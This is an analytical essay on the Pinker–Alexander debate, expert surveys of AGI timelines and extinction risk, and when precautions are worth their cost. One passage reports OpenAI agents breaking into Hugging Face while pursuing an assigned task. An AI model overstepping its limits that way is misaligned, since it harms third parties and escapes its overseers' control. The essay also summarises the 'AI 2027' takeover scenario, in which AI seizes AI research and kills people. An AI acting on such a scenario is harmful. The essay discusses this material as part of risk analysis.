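Pinker set out his reasons in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He thought that people who tell frightening stories about AI treat intelligence as unlimited power. He also thought they confuse being intelligent with wanting to dominate, though a mind could solve any problem it was given without wanting to rule anybody. In his view, they imagine a machine smart enough to outwit all of humanity but too stupid to understand that people who ask for paperclips don't want to be turned into them. He added that they overlook how engineers develop technology in small steps and test it before relying on it.

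Only the complaint about limitless intelligence directly concerns whether anyone will build a superintelligence. The others are reasons to think it would do little harm, so someone could accept them all and still expect superintelligence by 2030.

Pinker also worried that imaginary disasters use up resources. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, shared the worry but said it begs the question, because AI risk deserves resources if and only if it is serious. Freitas-Groff added that past mistaken predictions can't justify dismissing every such fear, and that one could make a moderate case for AI safety work while accepting that the probability of disaster was small.

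Other critics were ruder, including Émile (then Phil) Torres, who studies existential risk. In January 2019 Torres attacked the book in Salon and urged readers to look for more errors, which Pinker had "perhaps intentionally concealed". *A detailed critique of one section* gives a longer list of Torres's complaints about the chapter on existential threats, including misquotation and cherry-picked data. Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, recommended the Salon essay. He loved some of Pinker's earlier books but now complained of "unacceptably bad scholarship". Pinker replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) on the blog Why Evolution Is True, where the blogger remarked that Torres seemed hostile to the New Atheists. Misquotation is a serious charge and easy to check, but Pinker could correct every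 quotation in the chapter and still reach the same conclusion about AI, and Torres's opinion of the New Atheists is even less relevant to that conclusion.

In June 2022 Pinker joined an email discussion about whether ever larger language models would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Pinker, Gary Marcus and two others were on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Pinker also discussed alignment by email with the writer Richard Hanania, who published the exchange as *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*.

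On 20 September 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him anywhere, at any time. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander published his reply on 6 October, and Pinker answered on 23 November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

### What Pinker predicted

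Pinker first argues in the letter that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of than we do. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will overtake us. He says his argument requires nothing more philosophical than that.

Comparing one GPT with another doesn't by itself show that AI can surpass human intelligence, because a series can rise at every step and never pass a given point. The numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... keep growing but never reach 1. Alexander partly concedes this. He expects improvement to level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument for putting the limit in any particular place, such as just below human level. This is a good reply to someone who is sure that progress is about to stop. But to show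 that the limit is above human level, he needs a further argument, for example that the size of a skull restricts brains but not computers. The comparison also doesn't answer Pinker's further point that even a very intelligent system has to learn about the world by observation and experiment.

Alexander also says that Pinker seems to have found it implausible, at each stage, that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. He dates Pinker's first such prediction to 2019, around the time of GPT-2.

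The second dates from the 2022 discussion. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if you put two there and then add one. Alexander expected later models to overcome such failures, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem.

In July 2022, as quoted by New Savanna, Pinker objected to treating intelligence as "an undefined superpower" and preferred to speak of mechanisms whose makeup determines what they can and can't do. Aaronson answered that we already have superpowers by the standards of a few centuries ago, since we can summon any of several billion people onto a screen in our hands. You can't tell from Pinker's remark whether GPT-4 will be able to add two and one, so it doesn't confirm Alexander's account. But it doesn't help Pinker much either, because if a view of intelligence fits whatever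 the next model does, the failures of today's model are no evidence for it.

For 2023, Alexander quotes an actual forecast by Pinker. After noting that the AI systems of the day couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, Pinker wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". This is weaker than the view Alexander attributes to him, because it allows for models getting a little better each year. Whether the forecast failed depends on what you measure. METR's time horizon doubled roughly every five months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so on that measure Pinker was wrong. On messier work inside AI companies, Naam found much shorter horizons and slower growth.

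How much should a record like this count? Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pinker really did give each new generation of models a 70 percent chance of disappointing, while Alexander gave it 20 percent. Three generations then improved as Alexander expected. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should multiply the odds in Alexander's favour by

(0.8 ÷ 0.3)³ ≈ 19

and be about 95 percent confident that he is the better guide to the next model. They should be much less confident about his claim that the models will go on to surpass us, because no result so far has tested it.

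### What Pinker concedes

Pinker accepts some of this. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news item relaying The Decoder's report on the letter, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. The item also notes that many of the people driving that race come from the community that had warned about the danger.

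The first admission is about ability, so it affects how likely superintelligence is. Pinker still needn't expect superintelligence, but he should be less sure of any limit he would have drawn from the models of 2018 or 2022. The second admission is about danger, and it weakens his original case more. In 2018 he was reassured by the way engineers test a technology before they rely on it. If companies are reckless about what they release, he has much less reason to be reassured.

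According to IT之家, Pinker takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He thinks talk of doom does nothing to reduce them, and he recommends careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control. He also still holds that scenarios like the paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns everything into paperclips, mistake intelligence for a wish to dominate. The best reply is that an AI can do harm without such a wish. Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, gives the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. They were pursuing an assigned task, and breaking the law didn't stop them. But a break-in is far less serious than extinction, and this one is little evidence of when superintelligence will arrive.

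### The charge of ridicule

Alexander complains about Pinker's manners in a post on X, which Pinker quotes in the letter. He says that Pinker has contributed to "the mass discourse" mainly by making or repeating claims that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, that they are paranoid, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

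Pinker says this puzzles him. He apologises for any unintended offence, says he admires Alexander immensely, and denies ever criticising him publicly, let alone calling him paranoid. He stands by his claim that most of the doomer scenarios are "preposterous", but says that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person.

A March 2023 passage by Pinker, in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), shows why he and Alexander disagree. Pinker writes that people who worry about extinction by AI share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which he says "jumped the shark" when they moved from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with supercomputers full of uploaded minds. He says they start from a couple of assumptions and then build a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after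 another".

Pinker's complaint about the chain of assumptions is an argument, because it would be weaker if the assumptions were likely to be true. His line about the galaxy is ridicule, because people could hold odd hopes about uploaded minds however far away superintelligence was. The passage doesn't name Alexander, which is consistent with Pinker's denial that he ever criticised him. But Pinker was accusing rationalists of a bad habit of thought, and Alexander is one of the best-known rationalists, so Pinker was criticising people as well as an idea.

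The remarks about sex and lifestyle fail for the same reason as the line about the galaxy. Singal, who donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved, calls this the "Weirdo Argument". He grants that many of them are odd and says it doesn't matter. Alexander's charge covers remarks that Pinker passed on as well as his own, so Pinker can't answer all of it by saying that he never insulted anyone himself. But Alexander goes too far if he means that Pinker has contributed little except abuse, because Pinker had by then published his arguments in a book chapter and two long exchanges. Far more people may have seen the posts, which would explain why Alexander wrote of "mass discourse".

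Alexander is no gentler. He calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and says he would enjoy reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watching him squirm. Some of this is a joke about duelling, which Pinker had joked about too. The insults have no bearing on superintelligence, since Pinker could have behaved as badly as Alexander thinks and still be right. To his credit, Alexander keeps Pinker's conduct separate from his arguments, promising to deal with the arguments first and impugn Pinker's honour afterwards. Alexander's list of Pinker's failed predictions is relevant, though, because it gives readers a reason to put less weight on Pinker's judgement about what AI will do next.

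### Moods with decimal points

Pinker opens the November essay with a passage from "AI 2027", the scenario Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In the passage, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and a chemical spray. The scenario is a fairer target than the paperclip maximiser, which began as a philosopher's thought experiment, not a forecast. But Pinker has picked the most lurid part of one of the scenario's two endings. Each detail in a story makes it less likely that events will follow it exactly, so doubting the chemical spray is no reason to reject the outline, in which AI takes over AI research and people lose control of it.

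Pinker also tells readers that 2027, about six weeks away as he writes, was the authors' most likely year, though he adds that their median dates were "somewhat longer". In the scenario, AI becomes superhuman in 2027, but the killing happens in mid-2030, as the passage he has just quoted shows. A hurried reader could easily mistake 2027 for the date of the extinction.

Alexander puts the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points to each man in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker as calling such estimates "moods with decimal points".

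It's a good phrase, and it has some truth to it. Alexander gave 33 percent in 2023 and 20 percent this June, and Robbins puts his estimate at 25 to 30. A mood would drift like that, but so would the honest opinion of someone following the evidence, and we can tell which it is only by asking for the reasons behind each change. If the figures are moods, we should ignore them and rely on whatever we would have believed without them, which might be a low probability or a high one. The phrase would apply equally to someone who said 0.1 percent. Pinker's "preposterous" is also an estimate, a very low one, and he has to support it just as Alexander has to support his.

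Most of the other points Robbins picks out from the two men concern danger. Pinker thinks AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce is a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. Robbins also observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Pinker has since made his case on a podcast episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), which Michael Shermer, also a sceptic, published on 27 November. In his summary of the episode, Shermer asks whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where estimates of extinction come from. Of these questions, only the one about meaning bears on whether superintelligence is coming.

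### Did he owe Alexander a debate?

Anyone who tells the public that a fear is preposterous owes them a reason. Pinker had met that obligation years before September.

A well-known critic should also answer his opponents' best case, because readers will assume that he has examined it. The stronger his claim, the more support it needs, so calling a view "preposterous" takes more argument than calling it "unproven". On likelihood, the best case against Pinker in 2026 is recent progress and the signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Arguing against machines with "perfect omniscience" doesn't answer that case, since hardly anyone predicts omniscience. Alexander has the same obligation. Pinker's best case is his current one, in which he accepts how capable the models are and asks for safety engineering instead of prophecy. Pointing to three old predictions doesn't answer it.

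Pinker calls public debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He says they reduce a complicated subject to two sides, reward zingers, bring out the psychology of dominance, and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He has taken part in only one, which he and Matt Ridley won, but he didn't find it edifying. Alexander agrees that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but he wanted one anyway because he thought Pinker should have to face his own words in public.

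He has a point, because an essayist can choose which objections to answer and skip the awkward ones, which is much harder in front of an opponent who keeps asking. But the two men could get most of that benefit in writing if each sent the other ten questions and published all the answers. Pinker took up some of the challenge in his November essay by titling its first part "Really? Really?", the words Alexander had wanted to interrupt him with. Shapira, who gave a segment of *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* to the question "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?", was not a neutral party, since he hosts a podcast called Doom Debates.

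The challenge also included a bet, which Shapira lists as $5,000 against $1,000. By Pinker's account, an audience vote would have decided the winner. Whoever put up the larger sum would need at least a five in six chance of winning the vote to expect to break even. The bet would therefore be on who could persuade the audience. Pinker asked in his letter whether bets shouldn't be about verifiable predictions instead, and he was clearly right. He could name a task that he expects GPT-7 to fail, and they could put the money on that.

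## What experts and forecasters have estimated

Even a well-designed bet on GPT-7 would take a year or two to settle. Until then, a reader who can't judge between Pinker and Alexander may want to know what other experts think. Sceptics have often said that experts consider superintelligence unlikely. We can check this claim because researchers have polled the field for more than a decade.

### Etzioni's poll

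In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, suspected that Bostrom's book relied on surveys of the wrong people. He wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title reserved for distinguished researchers, and asked when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. He used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose "never".

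Etzioni added the last two figures together and reported that 92.5 percent of respondents put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The sum is correct, but it combines people who said superintelligence would come with people who said it never would. If we keep them apart, three quarters of the fellows expected it to arrive. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the headline could just as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think it inevitable. (That would have been an exaggeration too, since you can expect something without thinking it inevitable.)

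Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years." Etzioni then used such answers to argue that experts see no threat to humanity, although the poll hadn't asked about threats. In 2016, "more than 25 years" meant after 2041, which is now only fifteen years away.

The poll also left no room for probabilities. Someone who gave superintelligence a 30 percent chance of arriving within 25 years would have been right to choose "more than 25 years". Suppose, with invented numbers, that all 54 people who chose it thought so, that the six who chose an earlier date were 70 percent confident of it, and that the 20 who said "never" were certain. The average chance of superintelligence by 2041 is then

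(54 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.7 + 20 × 0) ÷ 80 ≈ 0.26

or more than three times the 7.5 percent that the poll appears to show.

Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's own survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. But only 29 answered, so "more than half" may mean fifteen people. Dafoe and Russell also grouped merely bad outcomes with existential catastrophes, much as Etzioni had grouped distant dates with "never".

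### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, has run the longest series of surveys. It asks when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a demanding definition of AGI, but a machine could meet it without being superintelligent.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round of the survey, which went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 answered, or 21 percent. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. About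 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

Respondents as a group gave machines an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest. The latest answers date from December 2024, the month OpenAI released o1, so the respondents hadn't seen most of the evidence people now argue about. They probably also included too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues used to find respondents.

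No individual need believe the group's date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst then has to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The simplest way to combine them is to average:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) ÷ N

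Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the machines exist by year t, and so on for all N respondents. If half of them put the probability for 2042 at 90 percent and the other half put it at 10 percent, the average, F(2042), is 50 percent, even though none of them gave that estimate.

### Newer polls and forecasts

For a report published in March 2025, the AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about one method and gave no date, so this result isn't a forecast that AGI is unlikely.

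In a small poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 percent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 22.3 percent thought it already existed, and another 43.7 percent expected it within five years. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so at least 18 percent of the researchers must have believed both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. Only 3.9 percent called AGI impossible.

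Cybernews also asked about superintelligence, and 12.7 percent of its respondents thought it might take more than 25 years, compared with 67.5 percent of Etzioni's fellows. The two groups are too different to compare exactly, since the fellows were eminent and Cybernews accepted anyone with a preprint. Another 5.9 percent said superintelligence already exists, so some respondents must have been using the word loosely.

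The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median estimate for its arrival was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

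Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has much earlier dates. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", forecasts by extrapolating from measured trends. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. The project's dates depend heavily on that figure and on the length of task an AI must be able to finish before it can replace a researcher.

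| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AGI as the Institute defines it, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| The Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
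| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

### Why the dates are decades apart

The estimates differ partly because their definitions do. Metaculus's weaker system has to pass a few written tests and play an old video game. The stronger one must also assemble a model car from instructions, which accounts for some of the four years between the two forecasts. The Institute's definition excludes physical work but requires the system to beat nearly every professional at everything else.

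The wording of a question can change forecasts even when its meaning hardly changes. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also take over every occupation. The second row of the table should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 56 years later. The 2016 round had a similar gap, which some readers of Yudkowsky's essay later blamed on the order of the questions. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the group puts the two questions to different people, so no single researcher has contradicted themselves. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large. Until someone explains it, a sceptic can accurately quote 2098 and an enthusiast 2042 from the same survey.

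Conditional questions cause a different kind of confusion. The Institute's 2050 leaves out every future in which AGI doesn't come this century. If one person held both of the experts' median views, their chance of AGI by 2050 would be

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

and they wouldn't reach an even chance until some years later. The calculation is only rough, because the two medians may come from different people. But "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel believes, and "experts think AGI is unlikely" is barely true for 2050 and false for 2100.

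Estimates also depend on who answers. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) put the same questions to people at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the rest and were more certain of them. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to attend such a conference. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the Institute's panel, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

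### The chance of extinction

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question in 2023. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers ranging from 0 to 70 percent. A year later, the median was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent.

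The question has no time limit, and it covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the many January 2024 headlines that left out loss of control and reported a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The median's rise from 5 to 10 percent in a year doesn't necessarily mean that researchers became twice as worried. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10. The mean rose by only about two points.

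Individual answers vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of respondents to the latest survey said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of 1,489 people gave at least 10 percent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also reports the pooled sample and the low response rate.

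Worried people may have been keener to reply. Suppose they were twice as likely to do so as everyone else, and let p be the true share of researchers who would say at least 10 percent. Then

2p ÷ (2p + 1 − p) = 0.51

which gives a p of about 34 percent. A bias that strong would turn the majority into a minority, but a third of the field would still put the chance at 10 percent or more.

Critics have also objected that AI researchers have no special knowledge of extinction and that an organisation concerned with existential risk wrote the questions. The first objection is a good one, because training a neural network teaches you little about how governments would respond to a dangerous one. But it applies equally to anyone who cites AI researchers as authorities for the view that there is nothing to fear. The second objection is weaker because Grace, who leads the survey, has also published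 a long list of weaknesses in the case for AI risk.

In another study, more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern in their own words, and only 3 percent named existential risk. Portfolio rightly says this doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because someone can give a catastrophe a 10 percent chance and still think more often about deepfakes.

The estimates in the news this autumn came from individuals, and their timeframes and conditions matter. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner, though the article itself gives the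 correct timeframe. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Irving spoke in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. According to SMARTmania, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff are over-represented. The interviews show that some insiders are badly frightened, but not how many. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction, or a comparable loss of control, was before 2050.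 According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg said 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

Superforecasters give much lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Both figures cover only extinction, and only by 2100, so they should be lower than AI Impacts' 10 percent even if everyone had the same view of AI. The gap between superforecasters and AI experts is harder to explain, because both groups answered the same question and spent months debating it.

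Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question and got a median of 10 percent, and their answers varied far less than people's. This result adds little independent evidence, because the models were probably repeating material from their training data. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

### How good have the forecasts been?

The 2022 tournament also included questions about the near future that have since been settled. AI won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. According to the Institute's own review of the tournament, both groups also underestimated how well AI would do by mid-2025 on three standard tests. The superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3 percent in mathematics, 7.2 percent in general knowledge and 20.1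 percent in reading, while the experts had given them 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent.

An event with a 2.3 percent chance happens about once in forty-three tries, so a single one proves little. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying, though they are not independent, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would have got all four wrong.

The Institute's newer panel may have made the same mistake. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, or substantially help to solve one. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and Alpöge announced his proof with Claude about a year after Murphy and colleagues published that forecast. If the 60 percent is spread evenly over fifteen years, the chance in any one year is

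1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

so the panel would have thought a solution in the first year quite unlikely. (The Clay Mathematics Institute has yet to accept the proof.) In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute itself said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

AI Impacts' dates support the same conclusion. If forecasters have weighed the evidence properly, new evidence should move their estimates later about as often as earlier. AI Impacts' date has moved earlier in each of three successive rounds, by 19 years in total, although different people answered each time and three moves in the same direction could be chance.

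Forecasters have also expected progress too soon. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast is one example. Another is the 2016 round of AI Impacts' survey, in which researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years. No machine could do so by 2022. In 2018, respondents to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that AI could feasibly take over 40 percent of all paid human tasks within five years. "Feasibly" is too vague for an exact check, but few employers in 2023 would have said that AI could do that much.

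Some forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had answered the 2016 survey. Their date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change could be due to chance, and the same people moved some of their near-term forecasts earlier. In late 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in "AI 2027", and that he now expected AGI around 2030.

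Most of the recent forecasts that underestimated AI progress were about tests a computer can mark, while those that overestimated it were mainly about robots, jobs or the arrival of general intelligence. This record gives good reason to distrust a forecast that AI won't pass some examination by 2030, but much less reason to distrust one that AI won't have replaced most workers by then. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate falls somewhere between these cases because it depends partly on how capable AI becomes, which they have underestimated, and partly on how people would respond, which nobody has a record of forecasting.

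### What the disagreement allows

Hanania concludes from the latest survey that AI researchers can't agree on anything. But their disagreement doesn't entitle an outsider to choose the lowest answer. Someone with no idea which researcher to trust could pick one at random, and their probability of extinction or disempowerment should then be the average, about 18 percent. Now take a reader who is 90 percent sure that the people who say 1 percent are right, and gives the remaining 10 percent to those who say 25. That reader's own figure should be

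0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 25% = 3.4%

A reader who puts the probability much below 1 percent would have to be nearly certain that the more worried researchers are wrong, and a survey can't justify that certainty. It is also defensible to ignore all the estimates because nobody has any expertise in the matter, but a reader who does so can't then say that the experts think it unlikely.

A commenter on Hanania's post points out that some of the people who give low figures probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Such figures already include the benefit of those restrictions, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a reason not to restrict AI.

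None of these groups considers the chance that such systems will arrive anywhere near negligible. Three quarters of Etzioni's fellows expected superintelligence eventually, and the Institute's panel, using a demanding definition of AGI, thinks it is more likely than not this century. Most of the median estimates for extinction are at or below 10 percent, which can fairly be called unlikely. The lowest is the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Someone could call that negligible, but that would be a judgement about how much risk to accept, which nobody asked the superforecasters to make.

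## How low a probability would justify ignoring it

Whether a 0.38 percent chance of extinction is negligible depends on how much it would cost to reduce it. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, but nobody would pay half the value of the house every year for the insurance. The same reasoning gives a rough probability below which the risk from superintelligence could be ignored.

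Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss L. If the catastrophe has probability p without the precaution, the precaution reduces the expected loss by p × r × L. It is worth its price when that is more than C, so p has to exceed

p* = C ÷ (r × L)

For example, a programme of safety research and outside testing might cost $10 billion and remove 1 percent of the risk. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $1 million, the loss L is $8,000 trillion. The break-even probability p* is then 0.0125 percent, or 1 in 8,000.

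That threshold is for the probability of catastrophe. If 5 percent of the scenarios in which someone builds a superintelligence end in catastrophe, superintelligence itself need only be more than 0.25 percent likely, or 1 in 400, to justify the programme. On these assumptions, someone who is 99 percent sure that nobody will build one should still want the programme.

The p in the formula has to be the probability if nobody takes the precaution. Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on what people choose to do, and he has heard people at AI companies use it as if their own choices made no difference.

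### Which input matters most

All the inputs above are assumptions, so it helps to change them one at a time.

| What changes | Threshold for catastrophe | Threshold for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0125% | 0.25% |
| A life is worth $10 million | 0.00125% | 0.025% |
| A life is worth $100,000 | 0.125% | 2.5% |
| The programme costs $100 billion | 0.125% | 2.5% |
| 1% of superintelligence scenarios end in catastrophe | 0.0125% | 1.25% |
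| The programme removes 0.1% of the risk | 0.125% | 2.5% |
| The programme removes 0.001% of the risk | 12.5% | Not even certainty is enough |

A tenfold change in C, r or L moves the threshold for catastrophe tenfold, so r matters most because we know least about it. We choose C, and people's estimates of the value of a life mostly fall within a factor of a hundred of each other. Nobody knows r to within a factor of a thousand, and it may not even be positive. Nielsen argues that practical alignment work speeds up AI by making AI systems more attractive to customers and investors.

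Some objections that sound like doubts about superintelligence are claims about r. Andrew Ng said that he wouldn't know how to work on evil AI productively. A commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that nobody can research the safety of a technology that does not exist, and that governments, universities and companies already take AI risk seriously. The first point, if right, would put r near zero for any programme, and the second would make r smaller for the next $10 billion than it was for the last. The post itself argues that a 1 percent chance of having a technology within a decade that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to warrant precautions. That agrees with the first row of the table but not with the row where the programme removes 0.1 percent of the risk.

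The formula also ignores what else the money could do. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes the same complaint as O'Sullivan, that the subject distracts from present harms. Suppose that malaria charities could spend the same $10 billion and save a life for every $5,000. They would save 2 million people. The AI programme would remove 1 percent of a risk to 8 billion people, which is worth 80 million lives multiplied by p. It therefore does better only if

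p > 2 million ÷ 80 million = 2.5 percent

This is two hundred times the original threshold, and with the 5 percent assumption it would require superintelligence to be at least 50 percent likely. The comparison overstates how many lives malaria charities could save with $10 billion, since they would run out of inexpensive ways to save lives before they had spent it all. The right threshold also depends on where the money comes from. If it would otherwise have bought bed nets, 2.5 percent is the better threshold. If it came from the $760 billion that Mukunda says four companies expect to invest this year, it would be little more than 1 percent of their spending, and 0.0125 percent would be closer to the right threshold.

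### A low estimate and the argument behind it

A sceptic whose estimate falls below the threshold still has to ask how far to trust it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report has really estimated is the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Write X for the event and A for the claim that the argument is sound. Then

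P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The catastrophe's total probability is then just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. The same formula explains why a proof that something is impossible shouldn't reduce anyone's credence to zero, since the proof may contain a mistake.

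Ord and colleagues think it is rather optimistic to assume that only one argument in a thousand is flawed. They cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though such mistakes can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

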